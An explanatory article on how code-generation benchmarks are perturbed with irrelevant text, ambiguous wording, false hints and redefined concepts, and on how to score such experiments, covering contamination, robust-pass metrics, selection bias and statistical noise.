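# How Distractors, Misleading Descriptions and Redefined Concepts Affect Language Models on Code-Generation Benchmarks

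## Code benchmarks and the reasons for altering them

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks for measuring how well a language model writes software. The model reads a description of each task and writes a program, which is then run against a set of tests. The score is the share of tasks on which the program passes every test. Researchers also alter the tasks by adding irrelevant text, making the wording vaguer, inserting false hints or giving familiar words new meanings, and then measure how the score changes. Each controlled change is called a perturbation, and the original task is its seed problem. A lower score is hard to interpret because it has several possible causes. The model may have failed to ignore irrelevant information, or it may have reproduced a memorised solution that no longer fits. The altered task may also be harder or faulty, or the difference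 may be due to chance.

### From description to score

HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), set the pattern for code benchmarks. It contains 164 short, handwritten Python problems, each with a function signature, a docstring (the plain-English comment at the start of a Python function) and an average of 7.7 tests. One problem asks for the sum of the odd elements in even positions of a list. Positions count from zero, so the answer for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 is 5 + 7 = 12.

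Many different programs can do the same job, so Chen and colleagues ran tests instead of comparing the model's text with a reference solution. When they tried BLEU, a measure of shared wording, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. The test oracle is whatever decides whether a program is correct, in this case the tests. An oracle can be too lenient. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) notes that when a later team wrote many more tests for HumanEval, scores dropped by up to 8 percent.

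Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can yield a right program the first time and a wrong one the next. The standard score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k programs sampled for a problem is correct. Sampling exactly k programs gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore sampled a larger number n (they used 200) for each problem x and counted the programs that passed, c(x). For N problems, the estimate is

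$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{\binom{n-c(x)}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction after the summation sign is the share of all possible sets of k programs, drawn from the n, that contain no correct one. With ten samples of which three are correct, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The simpler estimate, 1 − 0.7², gives 0.51 and is too low on average. Codex, the OpenAI model that the paper introduced, scored 28.8 percent at pass@1 and solved 70.2 percent of the problems with 100 samples per problem. Pass@1 has since become the usual measure. It is often computed from a single answer per problem, in which case each HumanEval problem changes the score by 0.6 of a percentage point.

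MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is larger and plainer. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, had crowd workers write 974 small tasks, typically one sentence long, each with three tests that are included in the prompt. Their largest model solved 59.6 percent of the problems when given 80 attempts at each. Some problems were vague (one was to find "the number of squares in a rectangle") or had odd function signatures, so the team edited a subset by hand. On 100 problems in both versions, the score rose from 63 to 79 percent. The edits changed signatures and tests as well as wording, but 16 points is a large gain for edits that left the underlying skill unchanged.

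LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and Jain and colleagues label each problem with its contest date. Their 2024 collection had 511 problems with about 17 tests each, and it has grown since. A contest problem contains far more text than a docstring: a prose statement, numerical limits on the inputs, a required format, and worked examples that partly repeat the statement.

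*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on whole repositories rather than single programs. It contains 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects on GitHub, each paired with the human fix. The model is given the issue text, which averages 195 words, and the codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and must write a patch. The patch must pass the tests that the human fix made pass, as well as tests that already passed before it. The resolve rate is the share of issues for which the model's patch passes all of these tests. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent.

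Surplus code seems to have contributed to Claude 2's failures. When Jimenez and colleagues gave the model only the files that the human fix had edited, it resolved 4.8 percent of issues. When they cut those files down to the edited lines and fifteen lines on either side, it resolved 5.9 percent. The surplus code was already in the files, so it was not a distractor, meaning added material that has no bearing on the correct solution. Cutting the files also showed the model where the edit belonged, which may explain some of the improvement.

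OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a 500-issue subset of SWE-bench. Ninety-three developers screened 1,699 of the original issues, with three reviewing each issue, and a serious objection from any one reviewer was enough to remove it. This removed 68.3 percent of them. GPT-4o resolved 33.2 percent of the issues in the new subset, compared with 16 percent in the full suite. Scores rose within each band of difficulty, so the gain did not come only from a shift towards easier issues. The same announcement reports that GPT-4's score on a 300-issue subset of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7 to 28.3 percent depending on the scaffold, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code as an agent.

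*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to SWE-bench. It has 1,865 problems, 731 of them public, from 41 repositories. The reference fixes average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. The top score on the public set in the paper's 2025 tests was 43.6 percent.

### Little room at the top

By 2026, strong models scored too similarly on the older suites to be told apart. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5-mini solved 158 HumanEval problems (96.3 percent) and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 157 (95.7 percent). The leaderboard site CodeSOTA counts MBPP as saturated too. The same two models had more room to improve on LiveCodeBench, where they scored 52.5 and 51.1 percent on 1,055 recent problems, though neither was the strongest model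 at the time.

Scores are lower on the repository suites, but the highest achievable score may be lower too. The best result on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9 percent by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not reliably solve and judged that 59.4 percent had serious faults in the tests or the description. That is about 82 of the suite's 500 problems, so the highest score a model could earn without solving faulty problems would be about 84 percent.

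OpenAI has also withdrawn its earlier advice to use SWE-bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) put the frontier score on the public set at 80.3 percent and estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. If both figures hold, at least ten points of that score come from broken tasks, some of which have tests too loose to catch an incomplete fix.

Altering a benchmark can separate models' scores again without anyone having to write new tasks. It can also make the tasks more like ordinary work. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) point out that experts wrote most benchmark descriptions to be clear and complete, while real requests contain gaps and contradictions.

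### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to showing students the questions and answers before an exam. They may not memorize the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand to avoid contamination, because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories already contained solutions to Codeforces problems. This protection weakened once HumanEval itself was public, and Akli and colleagues cite an estimate that 8 to 18 percent of it overlaps with training datasets. Developers can search their training data for benchmark text and delete it, but this misses reworded copies.

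Benchmark tests check only what a program does, so a high score does not show whether the model worked out its solutions from the descriptions or reproduced them from training. Many cases fall between the two. For example, a model may have been trained on the same algorithm under another name, and reusing a known algorithm is much of what people mean by skill in a human programmer.

One way to avoid contamination is to test models on new problems. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems released after August 2023, which matches its release date, and that GPT-4o did much worse on those released after October 2023, which matches its stated training cutoff. They also found a group of models, mostly fine-tuned open ones, that did well on HumanEval and poorly on LiveCodeBench. Both patterns are consistent with contamination. However, new contest problems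 differ from the older ones and may be harder, and they avoid contamination only until models train on them.

Deng and colleagues tried to keep the problems in SWE-bench Pro out of training sets altogether. They chose public projects under copyleft licences, which they expected to deter commercial developers from training on the code, and bought private code from startups. The best model resolved 17.8 percent of the private set, but lack of exposure may not fully explain the low score, because the problems differ in other ways too. OpenAI has since found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though less than in SWE-bench Verified.

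A perturbation holds more of this constant. It keeps the seed problem and changes one thing, so each problem serves as its own control.

### Changes that keep the answer and changes that alter it

Let C(p) be the set of programs that correctly solve a seed problem p, and let p′ be the altered problem. A perturbation is meaning-preserving if C(p′) = C(p), that is, if the same programs solve both problems. It is meaning-changing if p′ requires a different program, so that a solution to p now fails.

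In one HumanEval problem, the program must sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the correct answer is 12. Adding a paragraph before the problem about a warehouse that stores its stock counts in a list doesn't change the correct program. Changing the single word "even" to "odd" does, and the correct answer for the same list becomes 1.

Suppose a model has memorised the seed solution and produces it regardless of the surrounding text. It passes the warehouse version every time, so a study that used only changes of that kind would rate it perfectly robust. But it fails the one-word edit because it still returns 12. Seed regression means answering an altered problem with the solution to its seed problem, and only a perturbation that changes the problem's meaning can reveal it.

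Meaning-changing perturbations alone can't show that a model is relying on the seed solution, because the model may also fail if the new task is harder or if any edit disrupts it. Testing a meaning-preserving change of similar size gives a rough estimate of how much the edit itself lowers performance. The failed program is also useful evidence. If it returns 12, as the seed solution would, that suggests reliance on the seed solution much more directly than a crash does.

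Distractors and misleading descriptions are both meaning-preserving changes. Misleading descriptions are false hints, comments, names or diagnoses placed beside a task whose correct solution has not changed. A redefinition, which gives a familiar word, function, operator or convention a new meaning in the prompt, is meaning-changing. Blurred wording falls between the two. In one HumanEval task, the model must insert a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list. Akli and colleagues made a variant in which the instruction is only to insert the number into the list. Many programs would satisfy that sentence alone, but the tests still accept only the original behaviour, and only a single worked example shows what that behaviour is.

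### From word problems to programs

Research on distractors in language-model prompts owes much to a study of school arithmetic. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In their opening example, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The task is to find Jessica's current age. The added sentence says that Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

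Templates varied the topic of the added sentence, the names in it and the size of its numbers, which gave 58,052 variants, and the team tested a sample of 4,000. With a prompt that showed how to reason step by step, a version of Codex solved 95.0 percent of the original problems and 72.4 percent of the variants. It solved every sampled variant for only 6 percent of the original problems. This figure sounds worse than it is because the sample holds about forty variants per problem. Even a model that solved 95 percent of variants, with independent errors, would solve all forty only about 13 percent of the time.

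The choice of seed problems also inflates the starting score, because the team kept only those that at least one of its prompting methods had solved, so some loss was likely after any edit. The comparison between kinds of added sentence avoids this problem and is more informative. Under the same prompt, accuracy was 80.7 percent when the added sentence was off topic and 63.1 percent when it was on topic, so apparent relevance caused much of the loss. Simple remedies recovered part of it. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4 to 77.8 percent, and taking a majority vote over 20 answers raised it to 88.1 percent. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) still found this sensitivity in later models, using a synthetic benchmark built to control the distractors more exactly, and found that training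 on strong distractors reduced it.

In one condition of the arithmetic study, the model answered by writing a short Python program, and its score fell from 83.0 to 54.4 percent. The relative drop (the fall divided by the original score) was 34 percent, compared with 24 percent for step-by-step reasoning in words. Shi and colleagues cite 2022 work by Jones and Steinhardt as an earlier case of irrelevant input affecting code generation. ReCode then systematically perturbed HumanEval and MBPP with a suite of more than 30 meaning-preserving transformations. A programming task has more parts that can be altered than a word problem does. Experimenters can change function names, parameter names, comments, type annotations and worked examples without changing the required behaviour, and in a repository they can also change thousands of lines of surrounding code.

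## How altered problems are made, checked and scored

A perturbation experiment begins with a set of seed problems, often a whole benchmark. The researchers edit each problem, check that it can still be solved, and decide whether the original tests still apply. They then run the model on both versions and compare the scores. A mistake at any of these steps can lower the score even if the edit did not make the model worse at solving the problem.

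### One problem in six versions

The table shows five altered versions of the seed problem "Return the sum of the even numbers in a list." For the list [1, 2, 3, 6], the seed problem's answer is 2 + 6 = 8.

| Version | What the prompt contains | Answer for [1, 2, 3, 6] | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | "Return the sum of the even numbers in a list." | 8 | Original |
| Irrelevant paragraph | The history of a village bakery, then the seed text | 8 | Original |
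| Irrelevant table | The bakery's opening hours, then the seed text | 8 | Original |
| Ambiguous wording | "Return the sum of the even items in a list." | 8 on the intended reading | Original, but they accept only one reading |
| False hint | The seed text, then "Hint: the loop can stop at the first odd number." | 8 | Original, perhaps with additions |
| Redefinition | "In this task, a number is even if it is divisible by three," then the seed text | 9 | New |

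The hint is false because even numbers can come after an odd one. A program that follows the hint stops at the 1 and returns 0. Under the redefinition, 3 and 6 count as even and 2 does not, so the answer is 9.

Experimenters have to word false hints and redefinitions carefully, because both contain a statement that is untrue in ordinary usage. "Hint: even numbers are divisible by three" would make a poor test item because a sensible programmer could read it as a mistake or as a new rule, and would write a different program in each case.

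An ambiguous version of a problem may have no single right answer. For example, "sum the even items" could mean items with even values or items in even positions. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) points out that most code benchmarks assume each requirement has one intended interpretation, while an ambiguous requirement can lead to several functionally different programs. If the researchers keep the original tests, they measure how often the model picks the original author's reading. If those tests expect even values, a program that sums the items in even positions fails, although it fits the prompt. A fairer score would need separate tests for each reasonable reading, or a worked example in the prompt that rules out all but one.

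### Making the edit

Edits come either from fixed rules or from a language model. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used rules, and its collection became the template for much later work. The rules fall into four families. Ten rules edit the docstring, for example by adding typos, changing tenses, substituting synonyms or translating the text into German and back. Others edit the function name, turning find_char_long into findCharLong. The last two families edit code, so *ReCode* added the first half of the reference solution to the prompt. One family changes the code's syntax (renaming a variable, or turning a for loop into a while loop), and the other changes its format (adding blank lines, or replacing spaces with tabs).

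Rules are easy to run and repeatable, but they ignore context. One synonym edit in ReCode turned "are at least 4 characters long in a string" into "equal at least 4 character long in a chain", although "chain" is not a synonym for the technical term "string". ReCode protected function, variable and type names that appeared in the code, but ordinary words with a technical sense could still be replaced. In the running example, replacing "even" with "level" would ruin the task.

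A language model produces more fluent rewordings. In *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, a different team, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), asked GPT-4o to rewrite each HumanEval description in ten ways. Together with typos, synonyms and changes to the worked examples, this gave 12,834 variants of 164 problems. Any rewording risks adding or removing information. In the study's opening example, adding "avoid the empty string" to one description raised the number of correct programs from three to six out of ten. Ten programs per version are too few to be sure of the effect, but the added phrase states a requirement that the original description showed only through an example.

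Contest problems allow larger edits. *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) set such problems in stories, added irrelevant constraints, reordered the examples and changed the numbers.

Changes to repository code need stricter rules than changes to a short function, because a harmless-looking edit can affect code in another file. Swapping the two sides of an addition is safe for numbers but not for text, because "ab" + "c" gives "abc" while "c" + "ab" gives "cab". In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore made the swap only where a type-checking tool could confirm that both sides had a safe type.

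### Checking the altered problem

Human judgement is the usual check for prose edits. In ReCode, five annotators who knew Python compared 150 pairs of original and altered prompts. A majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90 percent of the pairs. Some of the other 10 percent may have been unsolvable, but the scale included "slightly changed", so not all of them necessarily were. If each altered prompt independently had a 10 percent chance of being faulty, a set of five would have a 41 percent chance of containing at least one faulty prompt.

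Researchers can check edits to existing code more objectively, by running the tests before and after. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 transformations everywhere it would fit in three projects, and all of the roughly 43,000 tests gave the same results. This is strong evidence that the edited code is equivalent to the original, but not proof, because tests cover only part of what a program can do.

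When a repository has an unfixed bug, the checks must also confirm that altering the code didn't accidentally fix it. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept a reordered or rewritten version only if the passing tests still passed and the bug's tests still failed. They also had a second language model check reworded issue descriptions, and human reviewers inspected 100 samples of each kind of change.

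### Keeping or rebuilding the tests

The original tests remain valid after an edit that preserves the problem's meaning. Keeping them also means that any change in the score must come from the model's programs, because the tests are the same.

Tests that were adequate for the seed problem may still miss the mistakes that a false hint encourages, which can make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose the original tests include only the lists [2, 4, 6] and [2, 4, 5]. A program that follows the false hint and stops at the first odd number passes both. Only a list with an even number after an odd one, such as [1, 2, 3, 6], exposes the error.

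In the same list, summing the items in even positions, counting from one, also gives 2 + 6 = 8, so the list doesn't separate this reading from summing the even values. The list [4, 6, 1] gives a different result for each reading: 10 for the even values, 6 for the even positions counting from one, and 5 for the even positions counting from zero.

When a concept is redefined, the researchers write a reference solution for the new rule, run it on a range of inputs and record its outputs as the expected answers. They should also run the seed solution on the new tests and confirm that it fails. The input [6, 12, 1] cannot distinguish the two rules, because both give 18. On [1, 2, 3, 6], the seed rule gives 8 and the new rule gives 9, so an output of 8 suggests seed regression. To detect this, the researchers should save the wrong outputs as well as the pass or fail result.

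### Worst-case scores

ReCode dates from December 2022, and the models it tested are long out of date, but its scoring method is still influential. Many of its rules make random choices, such as which letters to swap, so ReCode used each rule to make five versions of each problem (*s* = 5). Its main score, robust pass, counts a problem as solved only if the model solves all *s* versions.

Suppose the model writes *n* programs for every version of a problem *x*, in *n* rounds of one program per version. Let *r*(*x*) be the number of rounds in which the programs for all *s* versions are correct, and let *N* be the number of problems. Then

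$$\text{robust pass@}k = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{\binom{n-r(x)}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This is the pass@k formula with fully correct rounds in place of correct programs. In its main experiments, the team used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token, and generated one program per prompt. Robust pass is then the share of problems that the model solves in every version.

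The headline figures use an even stricter test, in which a model counts as robust to docstring edits on a problem only if it solves all five versions under all ten docstring rules, up to 50 prompts in total. CodeGen-16B, an open model of the time, solved 50 of the 164 HumanEval problems (30.5 percent) from their original docstrings and 21 (12.8 percent) in every altered version.

An average over the altered prompts would usually fall much less than the worst-case score. As in the arithmetic study, even a strong model rarely solves every version of a problem when there are many. If a model solves 95 percent of altered prompts and its errors are independent, it would solve all five versions of a problem 77 percent of the time, but all 50 versions only 8 percent of the time. Real failures cluster on hard problems, so the gap between the average and the worst case is smaller in practice. But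 a worst-case score never rises as versions are added, so robust-pass figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same edits and the same number of versions. An average better estimates what a user would experience with one ordinary prompt, while the worst case is more relevant if a single failure would do serious harm.

ReCode also found gains to set against the fall from 50 to 21. Its robust relative metric counts both the problems that the model solved originally but failed in some altered version and those that it failed originally but solved in some altered version. For CodeGen-16B and docstrings, the total was 58. If the 21 robust problems were all among the original 50, there were 29 losses and 29 gains. Counting every problem that the model solved in at least one version would have raised its score to about 48 percent. Much of what the edits revealed was instability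 on borderline problems, where an edit can turn a pass into a failure or a failure into a pass.

Some of this instability appears even when the problem is not edited. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with nothing changed between runs. One agent resolved 63.5 percent of issues on average, but only 49.1 percent when all of five runs had to succeed. For a weaker agent the figures were 34.4 and 15.5 percent, a relative drop of 55 percent. ReCode avoided most of this randomness by using greedy decoding. In studies that sample answers, a worst-case score means little unless the researchers also apply the all-must-pass rule to repeated runs on the seed problems.

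Metrics that ignore the direction of a change have a similar flaw, because chance variation alone can make them greater than zero. The 2025 HumanEval study generated ten programs from each prompt and measured "mutation bias", the average absolute difference between the number of correct programs from an altered prompt and from its original. It treated a non-zero value as evidence that edits matter. But if a model solves a problem half the time, two batches of ten programs from the same prompt will differ by 1.8 correct programs on average, or 18 percentage points. The study's average for a DeepSeek model was 12.8 points, and we can't tell how much of that is chance without a second batch from the original prompts.

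The study also reported the best score among each problem's variants, which luck inflates. With typos in variable names, DeepSeek averaged 68.9 percent across the variants and scored 79.1 percent when only the best variant of each problem counted. It scored 68.0 percent on the original prompts.

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measure robustness by how far the wording of a task description can move from the original before the model fails. They generate variants of the description, sort them by that distance, and test them in order until the model fails. The method gives a graded result for each problem and needs few runs, but a single chance failure ends the search early and makes the model look more fragile than it is.

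### Percentage points and relative drops

A fall from 90 to 81 percent and a fall from 20 to 11 percent are both drops of 9 percentage points, but the relative drop is 10 percent in the first case and 45 percent in the second. ReCode calls its relative measure robust drop, and *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) uses the same ratio with ordinary pass@k scores.

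Measuring drops in points rather than relative to the original score can reverse a ranking of models. Under ReCode's docstring edits, CodeGen-16B lost 17.7 points, a relative drop of 58 percent. The much weaker InCoder-1B went from 17 solved problems to 4, a loss of only 7.9 points but a relative drop of 76 percent. When a model starts with 17 solved problems, each one shifts the relative drop by almost 6 percentage points, so a large relative drop in a weak model can come from a few problems. Readers need the scores before and after the edits to interpret either measure.

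### How much chance can explain

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems as a random sample from a larger pool of possible ones, which gives a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

for a score *p* on *n* problems with one answer each. For a model that scores 90 percent on HumanEval's 164 problems, this is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 164), or about 2.3 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 85 to 95 percent. The standard error of a difference between two such scores, if they are independent, is larger by a factor of √2. A gap of up to about 6.5 points, or 11 problems, would then be compatible with chance.

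*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides this error into data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of problems, since another 164 might have been easier. Prediction noise comes from the model, which can give different answers to the same prompt. Only prediction noise matters for judging whether an edit lowered the score on these particular problems, but both matter for a claim about programming tasks in general.

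An agent's results can vary between runs even when the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, is set to zero. Researchers often use this setting to try to remove prediction noise. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development tasks, includes two sets of first attempts by the same model at temperature zero, under identical conditions. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5 percent) changed between pass and fail. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute such variation to rounding in floating-point arithmetic, parallel processing and how servers group requests. A small difference early in a run can change the steps an agent takes later.

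Setting the temperature to zero can also change the performance being measured. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested resolved 31.4 percent of issues at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly because a model that is unsure of an answer can then be consistently right or consistently wrong, and repeating the test won't average that out.

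### Retesting only the solved problems

Many experimenters use only seed problems that the model has already solved, because it can't do worse on problems it already fails. But this selection produces a drop in the score even if the alterations have no effect.

Retesting only the problems a model solved on its first run can make its score appear to drop even when neither the problems nor the model's ability has changed. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems and the model has a 0.8 chance of solving each one on any run. It solves about 80 on the first run. If the researchers discard the other 20 and rerun the 80 unaltered, about 64 pass, an apparent drop of 20 percent. If they also reran the 20 failures, about 16 of those would pass, and the total would again be about 80.

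The size of the effect depends on how the model's successes are spread. If *p* is the probability of solving a given problem, the expected drop is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

where the averages run over all the problems. If the model always solves half of the problems and solves the other half 60 percent of the time, its average is still 80 percent, but the artificial drop is 15 percent. If it solves 80 problems every time and the other 20 never, the drop is zero. The bias therefore comes entirely from the borderline problems, which are also the ones that an edit is most likely to affect.

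Mahmud and colleagues chose repository issues that Claude Opus 4.5 had resolved once, then discarded those results and ran the unaltered issues again to get a baseline. This removes the selection bias, because any luck in the first run affects the scores on the unaltered and altered issues equally. The selected issues are still easier than average for that model, so the measured drop may not hold for the rest of the benchmark.

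### Paired and repeated runs

Running the same model on both versions of each problem lets researchers compare results problem by problem. Differences in difficulty between problems then largely cancel out. Let *b* be the number of problems that pass originally and fail after the edit, and *c* the number that fail originally and pass after it. The fall in score is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and Miller's formula for paired differences becomes, for results that are simply pass or fail,

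$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a model solves 148 of the 164 HumanEval problems before an edit and 140 after it, a fall of 4.9 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of 3.6 points, and the result is inconclusive. But if ten problems went from pass to fail and two from fail to pass, the paired standard error is 2.1 points. The fall is then 2.3 times its standard error, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Readers can't make this calculation when a study publishes only the two totals.

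Pairing does not show which of the ten failures the edit caused, because some might have occurred anyway, so identifying them takes repeated runs. Averaging several answers to each problem also reduces prediction noise. For two typical models that score about 50 percent on HumanEval, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 11 points without either technique, 8 points with pairing alone and 2 to 4 points with both. The same method can compare two versions of a prompt given to one model.

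Smaller effects take more runs to detect, and halving the effect quadruples the number needed. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the calculations by Bjarnason and colleagues imply that it takes about nine runs of SWE-bench Verified to detect a difference of 2 points and about 36 to detect a difference of 1 point.

Adding variants of the same seed problems only partly makes up for having few seeds. The 12,834 prompts in the 2025 HumanEval study came from 164 problems, and a model that solves one version of a problem will probably solve the others. Treating the variants as independent makes the results look far more precise than they are. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similarity among related questions. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, this correction tripled the standard error.

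Testing several variants of a problem helps average out the quirks of any one edit. For each issue, Mahmud and colleagues compared 20 runs on the original repository with one run on each of 20 altered versions. Running a single altered version 20 times would have shown how much the agent's results vary by chance, but not how they vary across edits. Even with 40 runs per issue, they could distinguish a change in a single issue's resolve rate from chance only if it was roughly 25 percentage points or more.

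## Irrelevant text: background stories, padding, extra constraints and tables

Suppose a prompt contains the history of a village bakery, followed by an instruction to sum the even numbers in a list. The model has to recognise that the bakery is irrelevant, keep it out of the program, and still meet every real requirement. If its program counts loaves, it has mistaken the story for part of the task, whereas if the program sums correctly but crashes on an empty list, the model may have missed a requirement among the extra text. The tests mark both programs as failures without distinguishing between these errors.

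Irrelevant text also comes in several kinds. Random padding, such as blank lines or a scene from a play, is unrelated to the task. On-topic detail, such as "the numbers are daily sales of rye bread", shares the task's vocabulary but doesn't affect the answer. A story wrapped around the task mixes an invented setting with real requirements, so the model can't skip it. A spurious constraint, such as "the list comes from a server in Lyon", looks like a requirement, so the model has to determine whether it changes the program.

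### Long stretches of unrelated text

Long unrelated passages seem to do little harm to recent models on contest programming. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays in front of problems. On LiveCodeBench, the open model Qwen3.5-27B fell from 87 to 85 percent, and gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, fell from 89 to 88. The extracts lowered gpt-oss-120b's scores much more on olympiad mathematics, from 73.8 to 64.0 percent, and on graduate-level science questions, from 78.3 to 57.6 percent.

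Difficulty may explain part of this difference. When the team ran 30 of the mathematics problems 50 times each, the losses were mainly on problems of medium and high difficulty. Few of the programming problems are hard for a model that already solves almost nine in ten of them.

In the reasoning that the team inspected, the models briefly mentioned the Shakespeare passage, dismissed it as irrelevant and moved on. But they reasoned for less time when it was present. On the olympiad problems, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 11,876 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning with the passage and 24,180 without it. Most of the reduction came after the model had found its first candidate answer, when it would normally check its work.

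To test whether the surrounding text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning by an older model, Qwen3-32B, and had the model continue from the same point with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. It stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21 percent of cases with no irrelevant text and in 46 percent with 16,000 tokens of it. So a model can filter out a distractor correctly and still do worse because it checks less. Even when gpt-oss-120b was asked for maximum effort, its reasoning was about half as long with the passage as without it.

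### Padding and damaged words

In Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, "padding" means something much smaller: five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. The team also damaged the words themselves, with typos, missing small words, extra spaces, and split or merged words. A further group of edits added a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase. They ran two open models on HumanEval, with these results (percent solved, averaged over the edits in each group):

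| Edit | Qwen-32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 47.6 |
| Padding | 30.7 | 36.8 |
| Persona, emotional appeal or explanation | 17.8 | 40.2 |
| Word-level damage | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Romanou and colleagues found that the scores in the last row collapsed because the models copied the damage in the prompts into their programs. One answer contained the line "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which is the right calculation but not valid Python. The same group of edits lowered Llama's score by only 3.2 points on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, where a stray space in the answer does no harm. Qwen's score fell by 14.9 points there, so it also had some trouble understanding the damaged text.

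Faulty test items may also explain the near-zero scores. A HumanEval prompt is partly code, and "number" in that example is the name of the function's input, so the edit seems to have changed the function's first line. HumanEval scoring normally joins the prompt to the model's answer and runs the result. If the team ran the damaged prompt this way, many of the altered problems were impossible to solve. The team found that 99.8 percent of 2,400 edited questions kept the necessary information, but this check covered six multiple-choice benchmarks and not HumanEval. The scores are therefore poor evidence of how well models filter irrelevant text.

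The padding results are easier to believe, because quotation marks at the ends of a prompt leave the instructions intact. With the padding, Qwen solved about 11 fewer of the 164 problems and Llama about 18 fewer. But the team ran each prompt only once and published no problem-by-problem results for HumanEval, so Qwen's smaller drop is hard to distinguish from chance.

### Distractors that resemble the task

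In the study of school arithmetic, an added sentence did more harm when it was on topic. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. None of its 11 datasets involves writing code. Three require answering questions from retrieved documents; three test reasoning in mathematics, science and logic; three test social bias and a model's attitudes to itself; and two simulate customer service with software tools.

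The team added a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", which is a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 with no distractor to 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with a random chat history and 48.0 with a hard negative. The average for gpt-oss-120b fell from 72.0 to 61.1, 54.9 and 50.2 under the same conditions.

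These averages are harmonic means, which weight the lowest score heavily. The paper's biggest drop, 80.6 percent for a small DeepSeek model with hard negatives, is due in large part to one customer-service task on which the model scored 0.8 percent. The arithmetic mean of the same 11 scores drops by about 45 percent.

The effect of distractors also depends on the task. Hard negatives cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on one document-based dataset from 84 to 33 percent, perhaps because a look-alike passage can seem to contain the answer. The dataset closest to contest programming is a 30-problem mathematics contest, on which the model scored 87.7 percent without a distractor and between 81 and 84 percent with each of the three kinds. A programming problem contains its own requirements, so I expect the effect there to be closer to the one on the mathematics contest.

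Lee and colleagues also sorted distractors by their similarity to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models reasoned for longer. Shakespeare text shortened the reasoning instead, so irrelevant text can apparently lower accuracy either by leading a model to consider related material or by making it finish early when the material is unrelated. Prompts designed to help models find the relevant text brought little improvement. Training that rewarded a model for picking out the useful information helped more, raising the small model Qwen3-4B's average score with hard negatives from 24.6 to 33.4.

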